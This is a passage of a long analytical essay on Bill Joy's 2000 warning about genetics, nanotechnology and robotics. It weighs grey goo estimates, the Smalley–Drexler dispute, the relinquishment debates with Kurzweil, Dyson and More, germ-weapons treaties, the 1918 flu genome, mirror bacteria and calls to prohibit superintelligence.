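So the warning would be long only if the machines wasted energy. Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory, but Freitas knew of no design that came close. He doubted that early machines would do much better than plants, which have had a very long time to improve and still use about 38 megajoules of sunlight per kilogram of carbon they capture.

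Freitas also seems to have overestimated the total heat. He multiplied 100 megajoules by the weight of all living matter, although by his own reckoning there is only enough carbon for machines weighing about a quarter of that. Correcting for this reduces the 20 months to about five. That is still much longer than Drexler's "matter of days", but it leaves less time to organise a response.

Freitas concluded that people could detect every scenario he examined early enough to respond. The least comfortable is "gray dust", in which airborne machines build themselves out of gases in the air and run on sunlight. He calculated that they could blot out the sun in two days, with only about three and a half hours between a 1% dimming, which instruments can detect, and complete darkness. He proposed a planet-wide net of extremely fine fibres as a defence. Small robots would carry it up from a million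 launch sites, roughly one per town, and one sweep of the atmosphere would take about a day. He hoped that better dust monitors would give earlier warning, and pointed out that the machines would stop multiplying exponentially once they began to shade one another, so the defenders could catch up.

Freitas's reassurance assumes that the defenders have nanotechnology as good as the attackers' and have already built their robots and put them in place. Against a deliberate attack, he imagined roughly 10²¹ tiny inspectors, enough to visit every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. He also recommended an immediate moratorium on experiments with artificial life that could forage for itself, except for biological work and software simulations.

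Freitas was more reassuring about accidents. He argued that a machine able to digest every kind of living thing would need long and deliberate design work, whereas Joy had written that grey goo could come from "a simple laboratory accident". Toth-Fejel, another nanotechnology enthusiast, had been depressed for months after reading Drexler's book because he expected grey goo to destroy civilisation. By the time he replied to Joy in *Why the future needs Bill Joy* (Toth-Fejel, 2000), he was more hopeful, partly because people who tried to design grey goo had found it harder than they expected.

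### Smalley's fingers

Freitas assumed that assemblers were possible. Richard Smalley, a chemist who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes (cage-shaped carbon molecules), thought they were impossible. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in September 2001, his answer to how soon they would arrive was "never".

Smalley had two objections, which Finney (2001) copied out for a mailing list in *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*. The first was the "fat fingers" problem. A chemical bond depends on all the atoms around it, so Smalley argued that an assembler would need a separate finger to control each of them. The fingers are also made of atoms, and that many would not fit in a space one nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across. The second was the "sticky fingers" problem, which is that an atom would often stick to the finger carrying it, so the assembler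 could not release it in the right place.

Drexler protested in an open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. He wanted to bring together whole reactive molecules, whose atoms are already bonded to one another. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, join molecules in a set order without gripping every atom. Freitas and Merkle added that many reactions involve only two partners, so one can sit on a surface while a single tip brings the other to it. Researchers had already joined molecules this way with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can move single atoms with a very fine needle. This is a good answer to the claim that the problem with fingers makes assemblers impossible, since much the same reasoning would rule out ribosomes.

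Smalley made a better argument in an exchange of letters with Drexler, published in *Chemical & Engineering News* and introduced by Baum's *Nanotechnology* (2003). Drexler had compared assemblers to ribosomes and to enzymes, the proteins that drive reactions in cells. Smalley replied that these work only in water, and that water-based machinery cannot make silicon crystals, steel or most of the other materials of modern technology. If Drexler's machines worked without water, Smalley argued, they would need a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries, and he asked Drexler to explain it.

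Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes, because positioning molecules is itself a powerful way to control how they react. In a flask, molecules bump into one another at random, so chemists have to choose ones that will react only in the desired way. A machine could keep a molecule away from every partner except the right one, then hold the two at the best angle, vibrating against each other, until they reacted. If a reaction went wrong, engineers could choose another.

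Smalley was not persuaded. In the letter that closed the exchange, he agreed that a robot arm could push two molecules together and cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. To get the right one, he argued, the arm would need something like an enzyme at its tip, with a large group of atoms arranged to guide the reaction, and that would again require a liquid. He expected that an arm could reliably control very few reactions without such help.

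Smalley overstated enzymes' need for water, because chemists had been running some enzymes in organic solvents since the 1980s. He was also unfair to treat Drexler's lack of a working strategy as a silent admission that the idea could not work. But his point about the short list of reactions is serious. A machine that copies itself needs a reliable reaction for every part of itself, and a single missing reaction would prevent it from doing so. Drexler had detailed calculations, but only experiments could show that the list was long enough.

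The New Atlantis (2004) judged that nobody had been able to sustain a scientific case against Drexler's version of nanotechnology. That may well be right, because proving it impossible would mean ruling out every design, including those nobody has thought of. But the lack of such a case doesn't show when assemblers might arrive, and Joy had expected the breakthrough within twenty years.

In his last letter, Smalley also complained that Drexler and those around him had "scared our children". He had recently read 30 essays by Houston school students. Nearly half of the students assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of those were deeply worried. Smalley promised them that no such mechanical monster would ever exist. But he had already conceded that a replicator might work if it was a water-based form of life, which would be rather like a new germ.

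### Factories that stay where they are

By then Drexler no longer thought that manufacturing needed free-living replicators. He and Chris Phoenix published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* in 2004. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) summarised the paper as saying that molecular manufacturing is simpler and more efficient with systems that do not replicate themselves. He had in mind a desktop factory of tiny machines, fixed in place and fed with prepared chemicals.

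Such a factory could still make the parts for another factory, so production could grow exponentially. But none of its machines could survive outside the factory by eating leaves. To make grey goo, somebody would have to add the ability to move around, find food and digest it, which would make the product more expensive but no more useful.

This takes away the main reason for building dangerous replicators. Kurzweil thought that only self-copying robots would be affordable, which had made the danger seem inseparable from the benefits. If Phoenix and Drexler were right, manufacturers could have the benefits without that risk. The design does much less to stop someone who wants to do harm. Drexler still thought that runaway replicators were physically possible, and a factory that could make almost anything might be able to make parts for them.

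Also in 2004, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported in *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* that they had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. They were more concerned about nanoparticles, very small particles of ordinary materials, and called for immediate research into their effects on health and the environment. This was a sensible priority, since people were already breathing them in. But a lack of published evidence is a weak reason to rule out a technology that few scientists had tried to develop. According to Physics World's *the future of nanotechnology*, many scientists had dismissed Drexler's robots as too absurd to consider.

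### The assembler that did not arrive

Joy's twenty years ended in 2020. Freitas and Merkle had suggested that the first assembler or nanofactory might arrive between 2015 and 2019. They noted that the first simple blocks that could copy themselves with human help were made in 1957, and that the first large machine to do so automatically, a Lego robot, was built 45 years later, in 2002. They added the same 45 years to the early 1970s, when biologists first assembled a living amoeba from parts of other amoebas. It is hard to see why the second interval should match the first, and an amoeba made of amoeba parts is very different from an artificial machine. Freitas and Merkle also said that the schedule depended more on money than on technical difficulty.

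Nobody had publicly demonstrated an assembler by the end of 2026. Drexler had been cautious for some time. The Oxford Martin School's *Don't count on nanotechnology to find the 'fix' for C02 emissions* (2014) describes a talk in which he compared the state of atomically precise manufacturing to that of digital electronics in the 1950s. According to notes by Open Philanthropy (2015), he expected development to begin with devices made of biological molecules and working in liquid. These would help to build more capable devices and eventually dry nanofactories.

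Researchers have made progress on some parts of the problem. Jean-Pierre Sauvage, Fraser Stoddart and Ben Feringa shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for molecules with parts that move when supplied with energy. In 2017, David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester made a molecular arm that carries another molecule between two reaction sites. The chemists can choose which of four products it makes by changing the order of the steps. This is roughly the kind of positional chemistry Drexler wanted, though with a far smaller range of products. Physicists in Australia have used scanning tunnelling microscopes to place single phosphorus atoms in silicon and make working electronic devices, but the microscope is vastly bigger than the devices it builds.

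Researchers at New York University have made tiny rafts of folded DNA that copy themselves exponentially. The rafts can't continue on their own, because the researchers supply the ready-made pieces and drive each round by changing the temperature and the light. An assembler would have to carry out precise chemistry, build a wide range of products and make all its own parts. No known device comes close to doing all three.

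### Organisms, which replicate already

None of these difficulties protects anyone from an engineered germ, because bacteria can already feed themselves and repair damage, and viruses use the cells they infect to make copies of themselves. Joy's main worry about genetic engineering was a "White Plague" like the one in Herbert's novel. This was a narrower threat than grey goo, since the plague would need only to infect people and could leave the rest of the biosphere unharmed.

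Biology has also moved closer to his timetable than nanotechnology has. Scientists had assembled a polio virus from scratch by 2002. Freitas and Merkle expected someone to build an artificial bacterium by 2014, and in 2010 the geneticist Craig Venter's institute announced a bacterium with a genome its researchers had synthesised. They had to put the genome into an existing cell, so the organism was only partly artificial.

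Recent official assessments treat deliberate misuse as a serious risk, but they do not support Joy's claim that "knowledge alone" is enough. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the US National Academies concluded that AI tools could already help people design toxins but could not design an entirely new virus, and that physically producing a design was still a major obstacle. The conclusion about viruses was soon out of date, because in September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that an AI model had written complete genomes for working viruses, although these infect only bacteria. The difficulty of laboratory work remains the best reason to doubt that lone individuals can do what Joy feared.

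That obstacle may be getting smaller too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international panel of experts with the backing of about 30 governments, noted that several companies released AI models with extra safeguards in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would give meaningful help to beginners trying to make biological weapons. The tests' failure to rule this out does not show that the models would give such help. But beginners lack practical advice on why an experiment has failed, and Joy, who was thinking mostly of information and cheap computers, did not foresee that a machine might supply it.

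The closest biological counterpart to grey goo is "mirror" bacteria, which Joy did not mention. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same set. Mirror bacteria would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, other animals and plants. Few natural predators would be able to control them, so they could spread through many ecosystems and cause fatal infections in a wide range of species. The scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror life, recommended that nobody create it unless new evidence showed it to be safe. They thought nobody would be able to create it for at least ten years.

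## Should dangerous research be given up, or guided?

Joy proposed relinquishment only after ruling out escape into space and building defences. Some people were already suggesting that humanity should colonise the galaxy with self-copying probes, and Joy noted that this might be necessary by the mid-twenty-first century if Kurzweil's and Moravec's predicted dates were right. But most people would have to stay behind, and he asked who would take responsibility for them. He also suspected that the emigrants would take their problems with them. They would take at least one, because the probes would themselves be self-replicating machines.

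Drexler had suggested an immune system for the biosphere, made of nanomachines that would find and destroy dangerous replicators. Joy replied that nothing could prevent such a system from attacking the biosphere, much as a person's immune system sometimes attacks the body. He quoted the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke on President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Clarke thought a total defence might be possible in a century or so, but that the same technology would produce weapons so terrible that nobody would bother with missiles. Joy concluded that no shield against genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) could be ready in time, and that developing one would be at least as dangerous as the things it guarded against. His argument is more convincing for nanotechnology than for biology. A defensive replicator is dangerous because it copies itself, which air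 filters and most vaccines don't do.

### How relinquishment would work

Joy did not list the research he wanted people to stop. He thought that rice with added vitamin A was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care, so he can't have meant all genetic engineering. He said more about enforcement, and wrote that checking gets harder the more forbidden work resembles permitted work. Nuclear inspectors can look for radioactivity, but a laboratory designing a germ to cure a disease may use the same equipment and software as one designing a germ to cause it. Joy therefore expected inspectors to need access to computer networks as well as laboratories, on a scale nobody had attempted.

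Companies would have to show outsiders secrets they would rather keep, and Joy expected companies and everyone else to resist the loss of privacy. He suggested compensating companies with new forms of intellectual property protection, but did not describe any. Stronger patents might partly compensate them, since a company loses little when an inspector sees an invention it already owns. But patenting an invention also makes it public, and Joy did not want dangerous knowledge published.

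Joy also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it, even if they suffered badly for doing so. Fifty years after Hiroshima, the physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the atomic bomb, had called on all scientists to stop developing weapons of mass destruction. The people who take an oath seriously are the ones who least need it, but an oath could still help expose violations, because employees know things that an inspector might never find.

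In *The Washington Post*, Joy made these ideas part of a wider programme, which the physicist Freeman Dyson quoted in *The New York Review of Books* in February 2003. Besides the oath, Joy wanted an international body to examine the dangers of new technology in public, and companies to insure themselves against the harm they might do. Technologies too dangerous to sell but too useful to abandon would come under international control. People would entirely give up only those so dangerous that nobody should ever have them. This programme is milder than the essay, and much of it is ordinary regulation.

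### The germ-weapons precedent

Joy's "shining example" of relinquishment was the American decision to give up biological weapons. In 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would end its programme and destroy its stockpile, without asking any other country to do the same. Dyson gave much of the credit to the biologist Matthew Meselson, a neighbour and friend of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. Meselson persuaded Kissinger that the programme endangered the United States more than any enemy, because such weapons took enormous effort to invent but a poor country or a terrorist group could then copy them easily. Britain soon followed, and in 1972 both countries and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

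The Soviet Union then broke the Biological Weapons Convention with a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The biologist Matthew Meselson found this plausible until 1992, when he took a team to the city and traced the deaths to the plant. Western governments learned the size of the programme largely from defectors, the first of whom arrived in 1989.

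The Soviet Union hid its many weapons workers for nearly twenty years under a convention that had no inspectors. Its programme therefore leaves open whether a properly inspected ban would hold, though a dozen people in a rented laboratory would seem harder to find than a state programme. Joy wrote that GNR would need a verification regime "similar to that for biological weapons", but no such regime existed. Diplomats had been negotiating one since the mid-1990s, and the United States rejected their draft in 2001. The defectors who exposed the Soviet programme are evidence in favour of Joy's reliance on whistleblowers.

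Freeman Dyson thought the world was far better off with the Biological Weapons Convention, even though compliance could not be verified and the Soviet Union had violated it. Without it, no country would have legal grounds to complain about another's germ weapons or to act against them.

A bigger problem for Joy than Soviet cheating was that very few governments or companies would give up cancer drugs or faster computers as readily as Nixon gave up biological weapons. Nixon's decision made sense whatever the Soviet Union did, because the United States could hardly imagine using the weapons. The convention also lets scientists study deadly germs to make vaccines and treatments, and microbiology has gone on much as before. It is a good precedent for banning a particular use of a science, but Joy wanted people to take the harder step of limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

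Joy's essay contains a closer parallel. In 1946 an American report, to which Oppenheimer contributed, proposed that countries hand over dangerous nuclear work to an international agency. The United States took a version of this to the United Nations, which never adopted it. *Tech Patriarch Sees Need to Keep Robotic, Genetic Genies in Bottle*, a newspaper article from April 2000, quoted the former American arms-control chief Paul Warnke calling arms control "an unnatural act", because countries have to tear down what they have built. The article pointed out that Joy wanted people to stop before they had built anything, which ought to be easier, but added that robotics and genetic engineering were already well on their way.

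### What a ban would cost

Kurzweil began his reply of October 2000 by agreeing that a responsible answer included giving some things up, and asked how much. Kaczynski would have given up all modern technology. Kurzweil understood Joy to want to end whole fields, such as nanotechnology, and thought this was both impossible and undesirable.

Kurzweil argued that the fields are too entangled to separate. Nanotechnology comes from engineers in every industry making things smaller, so there is no single programme to cancel. He supported this with a passage from Kaczynski, whom he introduced as "one observer". Kaczynski wrote that progress in medicine depends on chemistry, physics, computer science and much else, and that nobody can keep the good parts of technology while discarding the bad. Kurzweil agreed that the parts could not be separated, but he thought technology as a whole was worth having.

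When useful and dangerous research are entangled, that is a good reason not to ban the whole field, but parts of it can still be banned. Chemistry produces both medicines and nerve gas, and governments ban nerve gas without closing chemistry departments. Kurzweil's own alternative depends on separating some of the bad parts from the good.

He also warned that a broad ban would drive the work underground, leaving terrorists and other irresponsible people with a monopoly on deadly expertise. The Soviet programme supports this to some extent, because a government can pay for its own secret science, but terrorists usually can't. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and access to the open literature, yet its attacks with botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s apparently killed nobody. Small groups depend heavily on what other people have discovered and published.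 If responsible researchers stopped, such groups might keep what they had, but they would lose their main source of new ideas.

Kurzweil's appeal on behalf of the sick is harder to answer. He asked whether anyone would tell millions of people with cancer that all bioengineered treatments had to stop because somebody might misuse the technology. Max More, a philosopher and leading advocate of using technology to overcome human limits, had made the same point in May 2000 in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. He described ageing and death as the "serial extinction" of humanity, one person at a time, and regarded any delay in stopping it as complicity.

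About 52 million people died in 2000. If a ban delayed new treatments for ten years, and those treatments would have prevented a tenth of all deaths in that time, the ban would lead to roughly 52 million deaths. A risk of just under 1 per cent that everyone alive in 2000 would be killed leads to the same number of deaths on average. If the ban reduced the risk of extinction by more than that, it would save more lives than were lost through the delay, even without counting future generations. So the suffering of the sick isn't enough reason to reject Joy's ban, but it does mean he has to show that the ban would reduce the risk by a measurable amount.

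Max More thought that giving up the research would increase the risk. He put the chance of a successful worldwide ban at practically zero, since six billion people would never agree to one, and he noted that the world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are fairly easy to detect. A partial ban, he argued, would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to the hateful and the ambitious. The nuclear example is less discouraging than he suggested. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but by 2000 only about eight did. Restraint had been imperfect but worth having. Its failures matter more, however, if one small group can do as much damage as a state, and Joy's own premises support More on that point.

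More also had a reason that no evidence about risk could touch. Even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, he would not necessarily have chosen it, because he found mere survival ethically inadequate. (He scolded Joy for not doing his reading, though he himself had the bar conversation taking place between Kurzweil and Moravec.)

Kurzweil also argued that a country or company that gave up technological progress would commit "economic suicide". Like Vinge's argument that bans must fail, this is much weaker if all the competitors stop together.

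### Giving up designs instead of fields

Kurzweil's alternative was fine-grained relinquishment, which meant giving up specific dangerous designs but not the whole field. His main example came from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology. The institute proposed that nobody should build artificial replicators able to copy themselves in a natural environment. According to its *Foresight Guidelines*, this rule grew out of a workshop held in February 1999, more than a year before Joy's essay appeared.

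The institute's members also worked out how to design a machine that would comply with the rule, and Freitas and Merkle, who both helped write the guidelines, reproduce the details. A replicator could depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, or have a built-in expiry date. Its instructions could be in a code that a single copying error would turn to nonsense. That would prevent it from evolving, because evolution needs some copying errors to leave a working machine.

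Kurzweil was most interested in the broadcast architecture, which Ralph Merkle had developed. A bacterium carries both the machinery for copying itself and the complete plans. Merkle's design separates them. A central computer holds the plans and sends one simple instruction at a time to a vast number of tiny constructors, which carry out each one as it arrives. In one version, the instructions travel as pulses of pressure through the surrounding liquid. The constructors do not store the plans, so one that escapes stops working, and turning off the computer stops all of them.

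The design also has engineering advantages. Freitas and Merkle point out that a constructor without plans can be smaller and simpler, and that the operator can switch the whole population to a new product just by changing the broadcast. Danny Hillis's company had built a supercomputer on similar lines, in which one complex processor directed many simple ones. Living cells work in a similar way, with the nucleus sending out copies of genetic instructions that up to ten million ribosomes use to make proteins.

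The cell also shows what might go wrong. Ribosomes will carry out almost any message in the right form, and viruses reproduce by supplying their own. A broadcast system would have the same weakness unless its constructors could recognise forged instructions, which is why the guidelines recommend encryption. Even with encryption, the architecture would protect much better against accidents than against deliberate misuse. A thief or a hostile government that took over the central computer would control all the machines, and someone could also copy a constructor and give it a memory.

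Kurzweil acknowledged that existing life could not be made to depend on instructions from outside, because organisms carry their plans in their DNA. He hoped that nanotechnology might eventually replace the DNA with such instructions. Until then, the safest form of fine-grained relinquishment could be applied only to machines that nobody could yet build, and not to germs, which people could already alter.

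Enforcement was a difficulty for More as well. The guidelines relied mostly on professional ethics, cheaper insurance for companies that complied and commercial disadvantages for those that didn't. The institute opposed a strict ban on nanotechnology because even one that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave 0.01 per cent of developers free to go ahead. That is true, but the same objection applies to the institute's own rule. More recognised this, and expected careless or malevolent developers to ignore fine-grained limits too. He proposed that open societies develop the technology faster, so that they would have the best defences.

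Kurzweil also wanted defences against hostile replicators, but these conflicted with the Foresight rule he endorsed, which allows nothing to copy itself outdoors. According to Lewis (2009), he thought that any immune system against such replicators would itself need self-replicating nanotechnology. That system would have to work outdoors. He might have avoided the contradiction by having the defenders take their instructions from a central broadcast, though the attackers would then know to jam it.

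### The comparison with computer viruses

Kurzweil drew "a small measure of comfort" from the history of computer viruses. When these self-replicating programs first appeared, people feared that they would eventually destroy the networks they infected. But engineers developed fairly effective defences, and Kurzweil put the damage at much less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit from computers and communications.

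He did not say how he had worked this out, but the "I Love You" virus allows a rough check. It spread around the world in May 2000, and press estimates of the damage started at around $5 billion. For the damage from this virus alone to be less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefits of computing that year, those benefits would have had to exceed $5 trillion, or about 15 percent of everything the world produced. That is high but not absurd, and the damage estimates were probably inflated, so he may have been about right.

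Joy used the same virus to argue the opposite. The day after it struck, he told an audience that someone might soon be able to distribute a "self-propagating bomb" just as easily, according to The Harvard Crimson.

Kurzweil knew the obvious objection, that computer viruses don't usually kill anyone, and thought it helped his case. More people write them because they are not deadly, and society responds in a relaxed way for the same reason. A lethal replicator would have fewer authors and would meet a much more intense response. He was probably right about both, but effort can't always make up for lost time. In 2020 governments and companies responded to COVID-19 with enormous energy. They had the genome of the virus in January and the first fully tested vaccines in December, which was astonishingly fast by past standards. Well over a million people had died in the meantime. A software company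 can often send out a repair within days. (Even the record for software looks less comforting after the rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks in 2026.)

The ratio of damage to benefit is also the wrong measure for a rare catastrophe. A technology might do a thousand times as much good as harm in every normal year, but also have a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing everybody. Its record would look excellent until the catastrophe happened, yet the risk over a century would be nearly 10 per cent.

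### Dyson and the rules for gene splicing

Joy had quoted Dyson's remarks about the lure of nuclear weapons at length, and the two debated at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2001. To make the event more interesting, Dyson took an extreme libertarian position, in which the loss of freedom is one of the harms of any ban. He agreed that the dangers were real but strongly opposed Joy's remedies, and complained that Joy had ignored how well biologists had regulated themselves.

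When biologists learned to splice genes in the 1970s, two of them, Maxine Singer and Paul Berg, called for a halt until people had assessed the dangers, such as somebody putting the gene for a deadly toxin into bacteria that normally live in people. Laboratories everywhere stopped the work for ten months. Biologists then worked out rules at conferences, most famously at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The rules matched containment to risk and forbade the most dangerous experiments. Dyson reported that the work had caused no serious health hazard in the 25 years since.

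Both Joy and Kurzweil could cite this episode as support. For ten months biologists relinquished a whole technique, as Joy proposed, and the halt worked, which Kurzweil might not have expected. The rules that replaced it were fine-grained, which fits Kurzweil's position. Biologists soon relaxed them because the experiments turned out to be safer than people had feared, so the good record is partly due to luck and doesn't show how well the rules would have contained something really dangerous.

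The biologists also had a strong incentive to cooperate. Lewis argues that the Asilomar conference had to show that scientists could use an existing technique safely and regulate themselves, whereas self-replicating nanotechnology was still decades away and nobody was waiting for permission to begin. Most gene splicers in 1975 were university researchers who depended on public grants, while Joy was worried about companies all over the world.

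Dyson ended his case by comparing dangerous experiments to dangerous books. In 1644 the poet John Milton asked the English Parliament not to require a licence for printing. Europe was in the middle of religious wars, so it was reasonable to fear that a book might get people killed. Milton agreed that authorities should punish harmful books, but only "thereafter", once they had done some damage. Dyson thought the same advice might still be good for experiments.

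This comparison, though attractive, fails in the worst case, because nobody can punish researchers after their experiment has killed everyone. It also conflicts with Dyson's own best example, the Asilomar rules, which prohibited certain experiments before anyone had done them. Milton opposed this kind of prior restraint.

### Was it only a matter of granularity?

Kurzweil wrote that he and Joy had discussed these questions in public and in private, and that they agreed technology should advance and that people should attend to its dangers. If they disagreed, he said, "it's on the granularity of relinquishment". Both accepted that safety would require some intrusion. Joy would have let inspectors into laboratories and computers. Kurzweil wanted the police to use computer-assisted surveillance, and said intelligence agencies were already scanning telephone conversations for particular words.

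Some of the quarrel was certainly about how broadly to define the research that should be given up. Joy never said which research he would stop, so he and Kurzweil could in principle have written a list together and found they agreed on most of it. But three disagreements would have remained.

Joy thought defences would come too late, while Kurzweil thought they would mostly keep up with the dangers. This difference strongly affects the choice of policy, because someone who trusts the defences can settle for narrow bans. They also disagreed about what to limit. The Foresight rule restricts what engineers build, but Joy wanted to limit what people find out, because he thought ideas, unlike uranium, need no mining and are easy to copy.

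Joy and Kurzweil also wanted different futures. Joy borrowed the French writer Jacques Attali's idea that eternity is only one of several utopias, along with liberty, equality and fraternity, and he doubted that near immortality was worth an increased risk of extinction. He suggested that people look for happiness in something other than endless growth. Kurzweil saw the growth of knowledge as close to the purpose of life. When Joy endorsed Kurzweil's 2005 book, he said his views differed on "the balance of promise and peril", which describes their dispute better than granularity does.

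### The 1918 influenza genome

In October 2005, Kurzweil and Joy found a case they agreed on. Researchers had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed about 50 million people in 1918, and the American government had put its full genome in GenBank, a public database. *Science*, which published some of the work, had made this a condition of publication. Almost at once, on 9 October, Kurzweil called for the data's immediate removal (KurzweilAI, *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be 'un-published'*, 2005). Eight days later, he and Joy published an article together in *The New York Times*.

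Kurzweil and Joy (2005), in *A recipe for destruction*, called publishing the 1918 influenza genome "extremely foolish" and thought the genome was more dangerous than the design of an atomic bomb. A bomb-maker needs plutonium or enriched uranium, but someone with the genome could add the eight published genes to an ordinary influenza virus. The virus might also kill tens or even hundreds of millions of people, compared with perhaps a million for an atomic bomb in an American city.

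They proposed that scientists publish particular findings, such as which mutation helped make the virus so deadly, and share the full sequence only with researchers who passed a security check. They also wanted international agreements among scientific organisations to limit such publications, and a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses.

Each man had moved towards the other. Kurzweil was now asking people to restrict knowledge as well as devices, and Joy was asking for a very large defensive effort. They wanted to restrict one genome, which is about as fine-grained as relinquishment can get.

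Kurzweil and Joy admitted that un-publishing the genome would be like gathering horses back into the barn, and it has remained public. It is mildly reassuring that nobody is known to have used it as a weapon, though they probably made doing so sound easier than it was, and many people now have some immunity to related viruses. Their proposal was tested again a few years later, when researchers altered the bird flu virus H5N1 in the laboratory. The World Health Organization recommended in February 2012 that the scientists publish the full details, according to Science 2.0's *Disease*. There was then no reliable way to share the details with only some scientists, so the choice was largely between publishing everything and withholding it from everyone, which would have helped nobody.

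### What they recommended later

Joy had signed a contract for a book on the dangers and moved into a New York hotel, with one room full of books about plague and nuclear explosions. He was there on 11 September 2001. Afterwards thousands of others began writing about terrorism, and he eventually dropped the project. In 2005 he joined the venture-capital firm Kleiner Perkins.

In *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*, a talk at the TED conference in February 2006, Joy said that his article with Kurzweil had alarmed his partners. They examined how prepared the world was for a pandemic, found about ten gaps and raised $200 million to invest in filling them. The money was for new antiviral drugs, quick diagnostic tests, better surveillance and vaccines that manufacturers could produce quickly. In 2000 Joy had dismissed shields as unachievable. He still thought that technology alone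 could not solve the problem, but he now expected partial defences to reduce the risk, a more reasonable standard than perfection.

He also wanted to replace much regulation with insurance. A company that wanted to sell a new drug would have to persuade an insurer, rather than a regulator, that the drug was safe, and the most dangerous products would become too expensive to sell. This might work well for harms that an insurer can pay for, but it fails for the ones that worried Joy most. A pandemic that killed tens of millions of people would bankrupt any insurer, and an insurer that can lose no more than it owns has little reason to charge for damage beyond that. Joy had cited David Forrest's version of this objection in his own essay.

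Joy's main demand had not changed. He told the audience that people had to limit access to certain information, even if scientists found this hard to accept. But he had become less gloomy about the outcome. When Huang (2006), in *How much do we need to know?*, asked whether the human race would survive the next hundred years, Joy replied that he did not expect extinction this century, "though we could make a pretty big mess". He thought handling some information differently would greatly reduce the risk without sacrificing much innovation.

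Joy has said less about the subject since. In 2025 he gave a talk at Berkeley on fifty years of computing. The abstract, in Lifeboat Foundation's *50 Years of Advancements*, lists managing technology, climate change and the future of AI among the topics, but does not mention relinquishment. Joy still listed the *Wired* essay among his achievements, and described himself as an investor in and unpaid adviser to an AI company.

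Kurzweil became more firmly opposed to broad bans. In 2003 he wrote, in a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Kurzweil and Joy on the 21st century*, that relinquishment was "completely ineffectual as a strategy" because the technologies were advancing on hundreds of fronts. In *The Singularity Is Near* he still supported fine-grained relinquishment, but argued for spending much more on defences and warned that only a totalitarian government could enforce a broad ban. He was less confident about superhuman AI. He thought no purely technical safeguard would work against it, because a greater intelligence would always find a way around a lesser one's precautions. His best hope was that people would build such machines in a society with good values, and that the machines would absorb those values.

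Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, describes AI as both a source of new dangers and the best means of dealing with them, and concludes that people should be "cautiously optimistic". Morris, in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, quotes Kurzweil's recommendation that the powers of AI be "broadly distributed", so that its effects reflect the values of humanity as a whole. Broad distribution is a sensible protection against a dictator or a single dominant company, but not against Joy's extreme individuals, who would get their share too. In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, Kurzweil (2024) conceded that an AI general enough to stop an attack could also carry one out, which is much the same objection that Joy had made to shields in 2000.

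### Mirror life and superintelligence

Of two recent appeals for restraint, one concerns a particular design and the other a whole field. The scientists who warned against mirror bacteria in December 2024 were asking for something close to Joy's relinquishment, because they wanted researchers to stop before the bacteria existed. But their request was narrow enough to fit Kurzweil's position, since it left researchers free to make individual mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs because the body's enzymes have trouble breaking them down. The boundary is fairly clear, nobody is close to crossing it, and hardly anyone stands to lose money. These conditions are close to ideal for a voluntary ban, so we can't learn much from them about what would happen if a mirror bacterium were worth billions of dollars.

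In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers most responsible for modern AI, were among the signatories.

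In practice this is much closer to the broad ban that Kurzweil thought impossible, although on paper it is also fine-grained, because it names one kind of system and leaves the rest of AI alone. A biologist can tell a mirror bacterium from an ordinary one, but nobody knows in advance which improvement to an AI system would make it superintelligent, and each improvement before that one is valuable. To be sure of stopping in time, developers would have to stop early and give up safe systems that many people want. The companies working towards superintelligence have continued their work.

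## How did the press, the technology world and government respond?

Joy asked technology companies to hold back just as their shares peaked. The Nasdaq index, which includes many of the largest American technology companies, reached its highest close on Friday 10 March 2000. *The Washington Post* reported his warning that Sunday, and the magazine went on sale on Monday. Nobody yet knew that the boom was over, and Reuters presented the essay as a rare call for caution from an industry enjoying a "new economy". By mid-April the index had fallen by about a third because investors had decided that internet companies were overpriced, not because of Joy's warning.

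### The first week

Garreau (2000) reported the story in *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, a day before Markoff did in *The New York Times*. Joy told Garreau that he meant the warning to recall Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, so the flattering comparison that others repeated seems to have started with Joy. Garreau also quoted the internet pioneer Stewart Brand, who called Joy "the adult in the room".

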